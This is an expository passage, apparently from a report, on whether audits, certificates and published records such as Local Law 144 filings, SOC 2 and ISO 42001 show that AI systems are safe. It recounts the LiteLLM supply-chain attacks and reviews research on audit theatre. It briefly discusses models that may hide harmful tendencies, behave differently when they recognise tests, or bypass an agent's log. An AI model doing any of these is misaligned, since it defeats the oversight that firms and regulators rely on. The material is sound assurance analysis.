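Local Law 144 has been in force long enough to show how a duty to publish records works in practice. Suppose the retailer opens a shop in New York City and uses software to score job applicants. An independent auditor must have examined the software for bias within the past year, and the retailer must publish a summary of the results. It must also tell applicants in the city about the software at least ten business days before using it.

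The auditor calculates how often the software selects applicants from each group, by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of them. Dividing a group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group gives its impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most-selected group

If the software selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. American federal guidance has long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. The retailer could publish the 0.75, keep using the software and comply with Local Law 144, though it might still lose a discrimination case under another law. A competitor whose software selected every group at the same rate would violate Local Law 144 if it didn't publish its audit.

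In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to applicants. They found 18 reports and 13 notices, so fewer than one employer in 20 had a report that an applicant could find.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only software that plays a large part in the decision, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer without a published audit may be breaking the law, may not use such software, or may have concluded that its software falls outside the definition. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell which is true. In Zhao and colleagues' terms, the employer's compliance is undecidable, and the missing record is a list of the tools that employers use.

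The city could have investigated further but rarely did. *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller's office, found that the responsible city department had received only two complaints about hiring tools. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases. When the auditors made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, three quarters went to the wrong place.

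Relying on complaints was always likely to work badly, because an applicant who never received a notice has little reason to suspect that software was involved. Neither study measured whether the law made hiring fairer, but both found from outside that it was working poorly. They could do this because the law required employers to publish something. If the city had simply told employers to use fair software, the 155 students would have had nothing to count.

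### Why lawmakers ask for records

Regulators have good reasons to require documents. An authority can quickly prove that a developer failed to publish a framework, whereas proving that a model was unreasonably dangerous could take years of expert dispute. Records also make the other duties enforceable. For example, Illinois can penalise a misleading statement about risk only if investigators can compare it with what the developer knew, and internal test results are the obvious evidence of that.

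Expecting a check can also change how people work. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees performed better when they expected an audit, and note that staff sometimes tell outside reviewers about problems they had kept from senior managers. Bodkin and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions verified more and showed less automation bias. These findings come from other fields, but they suggest that an audit may reduce risk even if its report can't prove it did. Homewood and colleagues also warn that an inaccurate review could create a false sense of security.

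For catastrophic risk, judging the outcome instead of documents is a weak alternative because, as Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge, nobody can fully verify the outcome. The standard can also be hard to apply in advance. The phrase "unreasonable risk" in New York's abandoned ban needed no number, but a developer would have had to guess before each release how a court might later interpret it.

That defence is much weaker for systems whose harms are common enough to measure. Local Law 144 already makes employers calculate an outcome, the impact ratio, but they only have to publish it. The city could set a minimum ratio and require any employer below it to justify the software or stop using it. Employers would object that a low ratio can have an innocent cause, such as a difference in relevant qualifications, and a sensible rule would let them prove it.

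## What does a security or management certificate say about an AI product?

Firms also collect certificates that no law requires, often because corporate customers ask for them before buying. The company that supplies the retailer's agent might send the board a SOC 2 report and certificates for two international standards, ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001. SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 concern information security, and ISO/IEC 42001 concerns how a firm manages its AI. The board could read all three documents without learning how often the agent wrongly refunds a customer.

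### What the assessor examines

| Document | What the assessor examines | Time covered | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type I | The design of the controls on a described system | One date | A licensed accounting firm, with a separate statement from the client's management |
| SOC 2 Type II | The design of the controls, and whether they worked | A period, often 3 to 12 months | The same |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | The firm's system for managing information-security risks | Usually three years, with yearly follow-up audits | A certification body |
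| ISO/IEC 42001 | The firm's system for managing AI risks | Usually three years, with yearly follow-up audits | A certification body |

SOC 2 is an audit standard from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The client describes its system and the controls it has chosen. A control is anything a firm does to reduce a risk, such as closing an employee's accounts on the day they leave. An accountant then judges the controls against the AICPA's criteria. The security criteria always apply, and the client decides whether to add others, such as privacy. The result is an auditor's opinion, not a certificate, though firms often advertise themselves as "SOC 2 certified".

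The scope of a security report can be very narrow. METR's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2® Type 1)* (2025) covers only the design of security controls for one software platform on 1 August 2025, according to its title page. METR evaluates AI models, but the report does not assess the quality of those evaluations.

A Type II report is more useful because the accountant also tests whether people followed the controls. The accountant might pick 25 former employees and check when the firm closed each one's accounts. The report lists the tests and any exceptions, so a buyer can learn a lot by reading past the accountant's opinion.

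An ISO 27001 certificate is usually a page or two with the firm's name, the scope and the dates. To be certified, the firm assesses its own risks, chooses controls for them, and compares its choices with the 93 controls listed in the standard. It records the result in a Statement of Applicability, where it must justify leaving out any of the 93. A buyer who sees only the certificate doesn't know which controls the firm left out, and may not be able to tell whether the scope includes the product it is buying.

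### Why a management certificate doesn't describe a model

ISO 42001, published in December 2023, applies the same approach to AI. The firm must set an AI policy, assign responsibility to named people, assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, and correct what goes wrong. Like the EU AI Act's risk-management rules, the standard lets each firm decide how many errors are acceptable.

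The retailer's supplier could replace the model behind the refund agent and keep its certificate, because the certificate covers the process for managing such a change. That process has some value, since a firm that follows it will probably test the new model before customers use it, and somebody will be responsible if it goes wrong. But the board needs the test results, which the certificate doesn't include.

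The rules for certifiers limit how a management certificate can be used to make claims about a product. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, requires them to stop clients from putting the certification mark on a product or using it to suggest that a product conforms. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for bodies that certify firms against ISO 42001. Their audit teams must be competent to judge how a client manages AI, and they must allow enough time for the size and complexity of the client's AI work. This should make it harder for a generalist to approve an AI firm's paperwork without proper scrutiny. But even an expert team would look at the client's model tests mainly to confirm that the client runs them and acts on the results.

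### How a security scanner led to the LiteLLM attack

LiteLLM is an AI gateway, software that lets a program reach models from many suppliers through one interface. TechInformed reported that, in March 2026, LiteLLM's website described the company as SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 certified. On 24 March, attackers published two versions of LiteLLM that stole passwords and keys from the computers that installed them.

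The attack apparently began with Trivy, a free vulnerability scanner. Its maintainer, Aqua Security, describes the sequence in *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). In late February, attackers exploited a misconfiguration to steal a privileged access token. The Trivy team disclosed this on 1 March and replaced its credentials but missed some, so the attackers still had access. On 19 March they released a malicious version of Trivy. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels on a tool that runs Trivy inside automated build systems to code that steals secrets.

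Firms that used the poisoned tool had little reason to suspect it. It stole their secrets, then ran a genuine scan that produced the usual output. The attackers had copied the authors, dates and messages of the original code changes onto their own. GitHub, which hosts the code, displayed an "Immutable" badge beside each poisoned label, and Aqua Security thinks the attackers may have locked the labels deliberately after changing them. But the forged history contained some impossible dates, such as changes dated 2021 that built on one dated March 2026.

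LiteLLM ran Trivy as a security check in its own build system. In *Security Townhall Updates*, its chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), say they believe a compromised Trivy read the company's release credentials during a scan. They blame three weaknesses: every build step shared one environment, that environment held long-lived release credentials, and nobody had pinned Trivy to an exact version.

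The attackers then bypassed the build system and uploaded their versions directly to the Python package repository PyPI. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the code collected cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets and sent them to a web domain that resembled the company's but wasn't. Customers who used the official Docker image, a ready-made package of the software, were not affected because it pinned its dependencies to specific versions. The two companies' notices are consistent, though LiteLLM presented the link to Trivy as what it believed had happened.

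LiteLLM said the compromised releases were available for about 40 minutes, while Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) put the period at about three hours. At roughly 3.4 million downloads a day, that is about 94,000 downloads in 40 minutes or 425,000 in three hours, although many of those would have been older, clean versions. In August, *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that the releases may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations. A researcher whose firm said it was the first to alert PyPI said the malware was discovered because a bug in it caused a crash.

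### The accusations against Delve

Two days after the attack, TechCrunch reported that LiteLLM had obtained its earlier certifications through Delve, a start-up that sells compliance software. By 19 March, an anonymous writer had already accused Delve of fabricating evidence and of writing auditors' conclusions before any independent review, for audit firms that would sign whatever they received (deepdelver, 2026, *Delve*). The accusers said that 493 of the 494 reports they examined were nearly identical.

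The writer, who claims to work for one of Delve's clients, describes a platform that offered ready-made minutes of board meetings that had never happened. It also let the client publish a web page about its security before doing any of the work. The page listed a penetration test, in which hired experts try to break in, and exercises in recovering lost data, though the client had done neither.

Delve denied this on 20 March, saying that it doesn't carry out audits or issue fake reports, that only independent licensed auditors issue the final reports and opinions, and that customers may use their own auditor. Four days later it offered customers free re-audits and penetration tests. At the end of March, TechInformed reported that Delve still denied faking evidence.

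Delve's insistence that independent firms issue every report doesn't answer the accusation, because those firms could still have copied their conclusions from a draft. The auditors' working papers would help greatly to settle the matter, since they should show which tests the auditors designed and which samples they chose. The accusations concern Delve's methods in general and don't establish that anything in LiteLLM's report was false.

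### If the reports were genuine

If everything in LiteLLM's certification file was true, an accountant testing whether the company regularly scanned its software would have found that it did. Even the scan that leaked the credentials would have passed, because it ran on schedule and produced normal output.

A demanding auditor might still have helped. SOC 2 has a criterion on managing suppliers, and security auditors know to look for long-lived credentials in a shared build environment. Fixing any of the three weaknesses that Dholakia and Jaff identified would have made the theft harder. But the auditor's opinion would have covered the company's controls over a past period, while a customer installing LiteLLM on 24 March needed to know whether that day's version contained malware.

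After the attack, LiteLLM compared its previous 20 PyPI releases with the source code they were supposed to come from and searched them for known traces of the malware. All 20 matched, and none contained those traces. The comparison is direct evidence about those 20 releases, and customers can use the published hashes to confirm that they have the same files.

False evidence and misread evidence need different remedies. An honest, independent auditor addresses false evidence, but even a good auditor can't stop customers from treating a true report as proof that a release is clean. LiteLLM's next certification gave an unusually clear example of that mistake.

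### A new report and a second attack

On 30 March, Dholakia announced in *LiteLLM + Vanta* that the company would recertify for both SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001, using Vanta, another compliance-software company, and independent auditors. On 8 September, LiteLLM's *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* declared the recertification complete. The announcement doesn't name the auditor, state the period the report covers or mention ISO 27001. LiteLLM's *Data Privacy and Security*, which answers customers' compliance questions, also lists only SOC 2. The company may still hold or be seeking ISO 27001 certification, but a customer who relied on the March plan should ask LiteLLM.

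A second attack followed six weeks later, on 21 October. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traced it to a mistake in May, when the company published the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. Staff noticed quickly, overwrote the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key. By the day of the SOC 2 announcement, it had been exposed for 104 days.

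On 10 October, the attacker used the key to enter the tool and take an access token for the GitHub account that owned all of the company's code. GitHub normally requires a second proof of identity before sensitive changes, but not from holders of this kind of token. The attacker used that access to steal two engineers' tokens.

Some controls worked at first. Strict review rules blocked the attacker's proposed change, which would have made the release system build from a malicious copy of the code, but the attacker then used the owner's token to switch the rules off.

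Releases normally also needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed this rule to publish fixes faster, so that any engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. The attacker started the release as one engineer and approved it as another. Jensen and Wang point out that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the stricter rule anyway, and they think the attacker used two identities to keep the audit log from looking suspicious. An auditor who later sampled this release would have found that one engineer had started it and another had approved it, as the relaxed rule required.

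The malicious release was also signed correctly. After the March attack, Dholakia and Jaff had promised signatures that would let users verify that a release came from LiteLLM. In October, LiteLLM's own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malware, as the company acknowledged, so the signature correctly identified where the release came from. Comparing the release with the official source code, as the company had done in March, would probably have exposed the malware, because the pipeline had built the release from a different source.

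The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, according to Martin (2026) in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to.

The September report may still have been correct. SOC 2 covers a described system, and an experimental in-house tool may have been outside the description. An auditor who samples how a firm handles exposed keys can easily miss the one the firm forgot. If the report described the approval device in the office, that description could have been accurate, since LiteLLM didn't drop the control until October.

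Aqua Security and LiteLLM made much the same mistake. Each knew that attackers might have its credentials and acted, but left one credential working. Trying the old credentials would have revealed this, but an auditor would usually ask first for a written procedure for replacing credentials, which would not have shown whether the old ones still worked.

### Do certified firms suffer fewer breaches?

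One company's bad year isn't enough to establish what a certificate indicates about an AI product. LiteLLM might have had a worse year without any auditors, and thousands of certified firms had no attack like the one on LiteLLM.

Comparing the breach rates of certified and uncertified firms wouldn't show whether certification prevents breaches. Certified firms tend to be larger and to sell to corporate customers, so attackers have more to gain from them. They may also detect and disclose more of their breaches. Both differences would make certification look useless or harmful. But firms that already take security seriously are more likely to seek a certificate, which would make certification look more effective than it is. A fair study would follow similar firms before and after certification and count something that doesn't depend on firms detecting and disclosing their own breaches, such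 as stolen credentials that turn up for sale.

The same study would be harder to do for ISO 42001. The standard is only three years old, and a certified firm's AI can fail by giving customers wrong answers without anyone noticing. Such a failure leaves nothing for sale on a criminal forum, so a researcher would have to measure the errors directly. A buyer who had those measurements would need the certificate much less.

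## Why do organisations accept records in place of safety?

Few buyers have direct measurements of an AI product's errors, so they keep asking for certificates, and boards keep accepting files like the retailer's. Most of these people are neither foolish nor dishonest. Researchers in accounting and industrial safety studied this habit decades before anyone deployed an AI agent, and much of what they found applies to the retailer.

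### Audit as a ritual

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, gives the best-known explanation in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997). He describes how auditing in Britain and North America spread from company accounts to medicine, teaching, technology and the environment, starting in the early 1980s. He traces this growth to political demands for accountability.

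A ritual, in this sense, reassures people because someone performed it, whatever it found. Power argues that an auditor can't watch every lesson or operation, so the auditor checks the system that the school or hospital uses to check itself. The organisation therefore produces procedures, forms and signatures that an outsider can inspect. The auditor confirms that they exist, and the public takes this as a finding about teaching or surgery. After an explosion killed 15 workers at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, an independent panel found a similar weakness in the company's audits, which had mainly checked compliance and whether the required management systems were in place.

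Failed audits don't seem to put people off auditing. Blewett and O'Keeffe, writing about safety audits in South Australia, observe that enthusiasm for auditing appeared to grow after auditors famously failed to warn of several financial collapses. This makes sense if people blame the particular audit, since the obvious remedy is then another audit. LiteLLM followed the same logic when it planned to recertify after it was first attacked.

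Power's theory is hard to test, since almost any growth in auditing would fit it. Maltby's *There is no such thing as audit society* begins by acknowledging that Power's original paper was extraordinarily successful for an academic paper about audit, but that success doesn't show the theory is right. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) answers his critics with a model in which the work of producing an audit trail gradually shapes the organisation. Researchers could look for this at the retailer by checking whether staff had begun to handle refunds in whatever way left the neatest record.

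### Confidence without information

*Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) describes a narrower problem that is easier to check for. Evidence is probative if it helps to prove something. Probative blindness occurs when safety work assures people that a system is safe without giving them good grounds for thinking so. In the clearest case, the work would have produced the same result whether or not the danger was present. Such a result has a weight of zero on Bloomfield and Rushby's scale, like the retailer's million "allow" decisions, yet people become more confident after seeing it. Rae and Alexander find examples in accident histories and in everyday safety work.

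Organisations can accept records in place of safety without anyone lying. In *Audits, Culture, and the Reality of Workplace Safety*, Ben Hutchinson, a safety practitioner who studies false assurance, gave Kell the example of New Zealand's Pike River coal mine, where an explosion killed 29 men in 2010. The mine had a ventilation plan that supposedly followed the best international standards and listed sensible controls. The plan couldn't work in practice, but a manager who knew it existed had less reason to worry about gas.

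A plan like this also lets work begin. *Writing plans instead of eliminating risks* (Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae, 2022) calls a document an "enabling device" when it gets a project past an obstacle, such as a contract that requires a risk assessment. The document satisfies the requirement whether or not anyone has dealt with the risk. Over time, people may manage the document instead of the problem it describes. The paper is theoretical and has no data, but it suggests that people in a hurry to launch will be most willing to accept a record in place of safety. The retailer's file was also an enabling device, because it let the agent keep running.

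### What safety audits correct

The reassurance that audits give people would matter much less if auditors regularly found dangers and organisations then removed them. *Audit masquerade*, a study by Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae, examined whether this happens. It covered 327 corrective actions, the changes that auditors tell an organisation to make, from the internal audits of one large organisation. According to The Safety of Work, a podcast that discussed the study with Hutchinson, the audits had only a weak connection with physical improvements in safety.

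An auditor who finds an unguarded edge on a building site can ask for a guardrail or for a new version of the form on which supervisors report missing guardrails. Each counts as one corrective action, and the form is easier to finish. Still, one organisation's audits may be unusually poor. Its sites may also have had few obvious physical hazards left to correct, in which case most of the remaining corrections would involve paperwork.

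The same researchers then approached the question from the other end. Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024), in *How audits fail according to accident investigations*, analysed 44 reports on major accidents for what the investigators thought an audit could have done. They identified nine kinds of failure, which they sorted into four groups:

- Auditors misjudged how serious a threat was.
- Audits did too little about known problems that were getting worse.
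- People were confused about the purpose and scope of the audits.
- Audits neglected critical hazards, concentrated on paperwork over operations, or "failed silently", meaning that they missed a threat while praising the organisation's performance.

A silent failure is probably the worst for a board, because the praise makes the directors more confident just when they should be worried.

These 44 reports can't show how often audits fail, because they all concern accidents, and an audit that prevents an accident leaves no report to study. Hutchinson told Kell that he had gone through thousands of investigations and that very few discussed audits at all. Perhaps audits seldom played a part, or investigators seldom thought to ask about them. Hutchinson answered "Possibly, but it depends" when asked on the podcast whether audits improve the safety of work.

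Auditors know about some of the problem. In Hutchinson's later research, auditors spoke at length about sites that managers had dressed up for the visit, and said they sometimes had to accept that a site technically had what they were looking for. Dekker (2025) calls the general pattern "Safety Theater" in *Now playing* and links it to overconfidence in figures that show no incidents. Critics of AI governance similarly use "assurance theatre" for assurance work that produces confidence without finding or reducing danger.

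### Cheap records and paid auditors

Records take much less work to produce than evidence of safety. The retailer's policy engine produced a million "allow" decisions with almost no extra effort, whereas comparing 600 refunds with delivery data would take a few people a week or two. The count of decisions also goes up every month and fits on a slide, while the comparison might reveal problems that somebody would then have to act on.

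Payment may also influence what auditors report, since a company that chooses its own auditor can choose a more lenient one next time. Companies have long chosen and paid their financial auditors this way. Audit Reform Lab, a research group at the University of Sheffield, found that three in four audit reports on companies that later went bankrupt gave no warning that the company might be unable to keep trading. EY, the worst of the four largest audit firms, gave a warning for 20% of the companies that collapsed, and auditors outside the four did so for 17% on average.

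Those figures are bad, but they don't show that auditors missed the collapses because their clients paid them. Companies normally pay their own auditors, so there is no differently paid group to compare. The figures also leave out false alarms, so an auditor who warned about every client would have no misses.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) provides better evidence from a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The researchers worked with the regulator to change this at about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. The regulator randomly assigned auditors to these plants and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more for accuracy.

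Under the old arrangement, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Auditors under the new arrangement were about 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant, and the plants they audited later polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the change in payment alone. It does show that auditors could already measure pollution correctly. For many AI risks, auditors don't yet have an instrument as good as a pollution meter, and incentives to report honestly won't give them one.

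### Legal cover and spoiled measures

Managers also keep documents because they expect to need them in court. If something goes wrong, a signed form lets them argue that they followed the procedure, which is much easier than showing that the work was safe. Hutchinson thinks they overestimate this protection. He has read many coroners' and accident reports, and told Kell that courts and coroners are "absolutely scathing" about training that omits the main hazards of a job and forms that people signed without reading. He added that organisations impose most of this paperwork on themselves.

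A record can protect individuals inside the firm even if it does little for the firm in court. If the retailer's agent goes wrong, the head of operations can point to a file that the board accepted, and the directors can point to the head of operations. They all have a reason to want the file, but little reason to ask what it would have looked like during a fraud.

A record can be informative at first and lose its value once people have a reason to improve it. In a 1997 paper on audits of British universities, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. In workplace safety, a common target is the number of injuries that keep someone off work. Kell, who used to run a construction company, predicts that a manager who is offered a bonus for zero injuries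 will reach zero, while staff hold three-hour meetings about whether a cut finger counts. The count falls, but people also become less likely to hear about the next injury.

Pre-job checklists can also become paperwork that does little for safety, even when no bonus depends on them. Hutchinson described a study by Jop Havinga and Andrew Rae of "take five" cards, which workers at a large utility company were supposed to use to assess the risks before starting a job. Workers often filled in the cards for the whole week in advance. The cards rarely changed what anyone did, and people used them to justify decisions they had already made. Similarly, a firm that required its reviewers to write a reason for every refund they approved could soon collect thousands of reasons that had little effect on the reviewers' decisions.

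### Audit-washing and safety-washing in AI

Critics use "audit-washing" for presenting a weak or irrelevant audit as proof that an AI system is acceptable. The broader term "safety-washing" covers any work that a firm misleadingly presents as progress on safety. Both terms come from "greenwashing" and usually imply that a firm is misleading people on purpose. Intent is harder to establish than probative blindness, because an honest firm and a cynical one could publish the same report.

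Much of this criticism relies on argument, with little measurement. Goodman and Trehu (2022), in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, warn that a badly designed audit may distract attention from the harms it was supposed to reduce, or even excuse them. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, write that internal auditing "easily becomes safety-washing". They consider external audits better, but only with credible standards, and they don't think industry can credibly write those standards or perform the audits. They base their case on a review of earlier work and comparisons with other industries, and don't count how many AI audits have misled anyone.

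Manheim and colleagues argue that a fixed standard for AI will create false confidence. A model that can write code might pose no risk of helping bioterrorists today but become risky when better biological design tools appear, even if nobody changes the model. In early 2023, the software AutoGPT showed that text-only models could carry out multi-step plans. According to Manheim and colleagues, no internal audit had tested for this, because auditors were considering only the uses that existed at the time.

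Manheim and colleagues propose a permanent AI Audit Standards Board, which would keep revising audit methods instead of publishing one procedure. Auditors would examine how a developer builds a model as well as the finished product, partly because some attacks on training data leave no visible trace in the model. They would also examine the developer's safety culture. The researchers point to American aviation, where the regulator's assessments include employees' views of safety at their workplace, and to the pharmaceutical industry, where the regulator publishes its inspection results.

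Manheim and colleagues also offer financial accounting as a model, but the comparison is less reassuring. Accounting has had permanent standards boards for decades, and Audit Reform Lab's figures come from audits carried out under those boards' standards. A board can keep the rules current without making auditors willing to deliver bad news. An auditor who sets out to examine a process may also end up examining its paperwork, a weakness Hutchinson and colleagues found in other industries. Manheim and colleagues do warn that the industry could capture a regulator. Their board would probably also need something like the Gujarat reforms.

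*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks with their scores on tests of general ability, and found that many of the safety scores correlated strongly with ability. A developer could therefore make a model more capable, without doing any separate work on safety, and report the higher score as a safety improvement. The paper does not measure how often developers do this. A higher score can still reflect a real benefit. If a more capable model invents fewer return policies, the retailer's customers are better off, whatever the developer was trying to improve.

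Some of the strongest data on empty assurance in AI come from studies that don't use either term, such as Anthropic's test of approval prompts and New York State's audit of how New York City enforced its hiring law. Both results could have happened without anyone intending to mislead.

### Inspections that reduced injuries

In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) tested whether inspections make workplaces safer or are only a ritual. California's workplace-safety regulator had randomly chosen some workplaces in high-injury industries for inspection. The researchers compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that had been eligible but weren't chosen.

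Injury rates fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The researchers found no evidence that inspections led to lost jobs, lost sales or more business closures. Random selection makes the result much more convincing, because regulators often inspect a workplace after a bad year, and injuries tend to fall after a bad year even without an inspection. The researchers also took their injury figures from workers' compensation claims rather than employers' own logs, which would have been a worse measure because an inspection can lead an employer to keep fuller records.

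So inspection can reduce harm, but an inspected workplace isn't necessarily safe. If a workplace would otherwise have had ten injuries in a year, a 9.4% reduction leaves it with about nine. A notice in the lobby saying that the site had passed its inspection would be true, but a worker who took it as proof of safety would be making the same mistake as the retailer's board.

Results from hospitals are more mixed. American hospitals that want payment from Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, generally need either private accreditation or a review by a state agency. Lam and colleagues (2018), in *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals*, compared the two groups across 4,400 hospitals and more than four million patients:

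| Outcome within 30 days | Accredited hospitals | State-reviewed hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths, surgical conditions | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions, surgical conditions | 15.9% | 15.6% |

Only the difference in medical readmissions met the researchers' threshold for statistical significance. A patient who chose an accredited hospital over a state-reviewed one gained little, if anything, on these measures. Even the small differences may reflect the kinds of hospital that seek accreditation, because the hospitals weren't assigned at random. Both groups of hospitals were reviewed, so the study doesn't show that reviews are useless.

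*Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared patients admitted to 1,984 hospitals during the week of an unannounced inspection with patients admitted in the three weeks before and after. In inspection weeks, 7.03% of patients died within 30 days of admission, compared with 7.21% in the other weeks. After adjustment, the difference was 0.12 percentage points, or about one fewer death per 800 admissions in inspection weeks.

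Something the staff did differently that week seems to have saved lives, so changing their behaviour for an auditor may not have been only for show. But the improvement disappeared when the surveyors left, so they had observed a slightly safer hospital than the one patients normally used. *Do audits work to improve hospital care* summarises a review with a compatible finding, that audits imposed from outside raise awareness but have little lasting effect. Audits that staff start themselves are more likely to produce lasting change.

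### What would carry over to AI

No study has isolated what made the Californian inspections work. Unlike the internal audits that Hutchinson and colleagues examined, the inspections used outsiders, who normally came without notice and looked at machinery and scaffolding as well as documents. The inspectors could also fine an employer and order it to fix a hazard. Independence alone is probably not enough, because the hospital surveyors were also outsiders and their effect faded within weeks.

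The retailer's refund agent suits this kind of inspection. Wrongful refunds are common enough to count, an inspector can recognise one by checking the carrier's data, and the firm can quickly change the rule that allowed it. Someone from outside the refunds team could pick days at random and have the authority to lower the agent's £150 limit until the problem was fixed. The benefit would come from the changes that followed, and the report would be a by-product.

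We can infer much less from the Californian result about hidden objectives in the most capable models. An inspector wouldn't know what to look for and couldn't order a reliable repair. The harm is also too rare to study in the same way, since comparing 409 pairs of workplaces is useful only if people get injured at a fair number of them. The hospital result may apply better to these models, and the problem may be worse. Hospital staff took about a week to return to their usual habits, whereas a model that recognises tests can behave differently in the next conversation.

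Regulators could learn more about ordinary deployments by copying the Californian design. New York City, for example, could choose at random which employers to inspect under its hiring law, then compare their later impact ratios with those of employers it did not inspect. It would have to collect the ratios from both groups itself, because so few employers publish them.

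## Which evidence supports which safety claim?

An inspector visiting the retailer would first have to choose a claim to check, because evidence that settles one claim can be useless for another. The table covers seven claims that firms often make about AI systems. Safety arguments usually depend on some claims that aren't themselves about safety, such as the claim that the log contains every action, so the table includes those too.

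| Claim | Record usually offered | Evidence that supports it | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The log contains every action | The agent's own log, with an intact hash chain | A match in both directions between the log and independent records that the agent can't bypass | Actions by routes that neither record covers |
| The agent followed the rule | A count of "allow" decisions | Completed actions compared with the rule then in force, using facts from a source other than the agent | Whether the rule is any good |
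| The rule prevents the harm | The written policy, or a certificate | Expert review of what happened after permitted actions, and attempts by skilled people to cause harm without breaking the rule | Methods that nobody has tried |
| People can intervene in time | Approval records, a stop button, training certificates | Unannounced drills, timed from the first harmful action until somebody stops the agent | Responses to faster or unfamiliar problems |
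| Harmful actions are rarer than a stated rate | A period with no recorded incidents | A random sample from a complete list, judged by reviewers with a known catch rate | Harm below the stated rate, and future harm |
| The served model is the tested one | A system card with the same model name | A match between hashes of the tested and served files, with the same instructions, filters and tools | Whether the tests were any good |
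| The model has no hidden harmful tendency | Good results in behavioural tests | Nothing yet establishes this, though harder tests and evidence from the model's internals can lower the odds | The claim itself |

A firm can use a random sample to estimate an upper limit on the rate of harm only if the sample comes from a complete list of actions, so the firm should check that the list is complete before paying anyone to review a sample.

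The last claim can't be established for now, because a model may recognise that it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026) therefore wants outside evaluators to have access to models' internals. The retailer has no such access and couldn't do much with it. It should instead limit what the agent can do, so that its safety argument holds up reasonably well even if the model does have a hidden tendency.

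### The refund agent's argument

A better covering note would start with a claim that somebody could disprove, such as "In the UK shop, with the current model, instructions and refund rule, wrongful refunds stay below 0.5% of the money refunded, and fewer than one in 1,000 of the agent's actions are harmful." An action is harmful if it pays a refund the firm doesn't owe, refuses one it does owe, or promises a policy that doesn't exist.

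Suppose that in six months the agent took a million actions, including its messages to customers, and paid 60,000 refunds worth £2.4 million. The board can accept the top claim if it accepts these six:

1. The two limits cover the harms that matter.
2. The firm has a complete list of the agent's refunds and messages.
3. Wrongful refunds were below 0.5% of the money over the six months.
4. Fewer than one in 1,000 actions over the six months was harmful.
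5. If fraud suddenly rises, the firm will stop it before losing more than £20,000.
6. The agent serving customers today is the one that these checks covered.

To test whether the limits cover the right harms, the firm could ask its fraud team, its complaints staff and a consumer lawyer how the agent could do damage. One of them would probably point out that the agent might give a customer's address to a violent former partner. A limit of one in 1,000 is far too loose for that harm. The firm should give the agent access only to the logged-in customer's account, and make a separate claim, with its own tests, that the agent can't open any other account.

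The firm can check that the agent hasn't changed since the review by recording the model version, instructions and tools at that time and comparing them with the current ones. The firm depends on the supplier for the model version, so it should ask for a hash or a contractual promise of notice before any change.

### Matching the log with the payment records

To check the list of refunds, the firm compares its log with the payment provider's records. Each payment should have a log entry with the same order and amount, and each logged refund should have a payment. A payment without an entry may mean the agent bypassed the logger, while an entry without a payment may mean a customer never received the money.

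Payment records can't show refunds that the agent wrongly refused, because a refusal produces no payment. So the firm also needs to compare the log with the chat platform's own copy of the messages.

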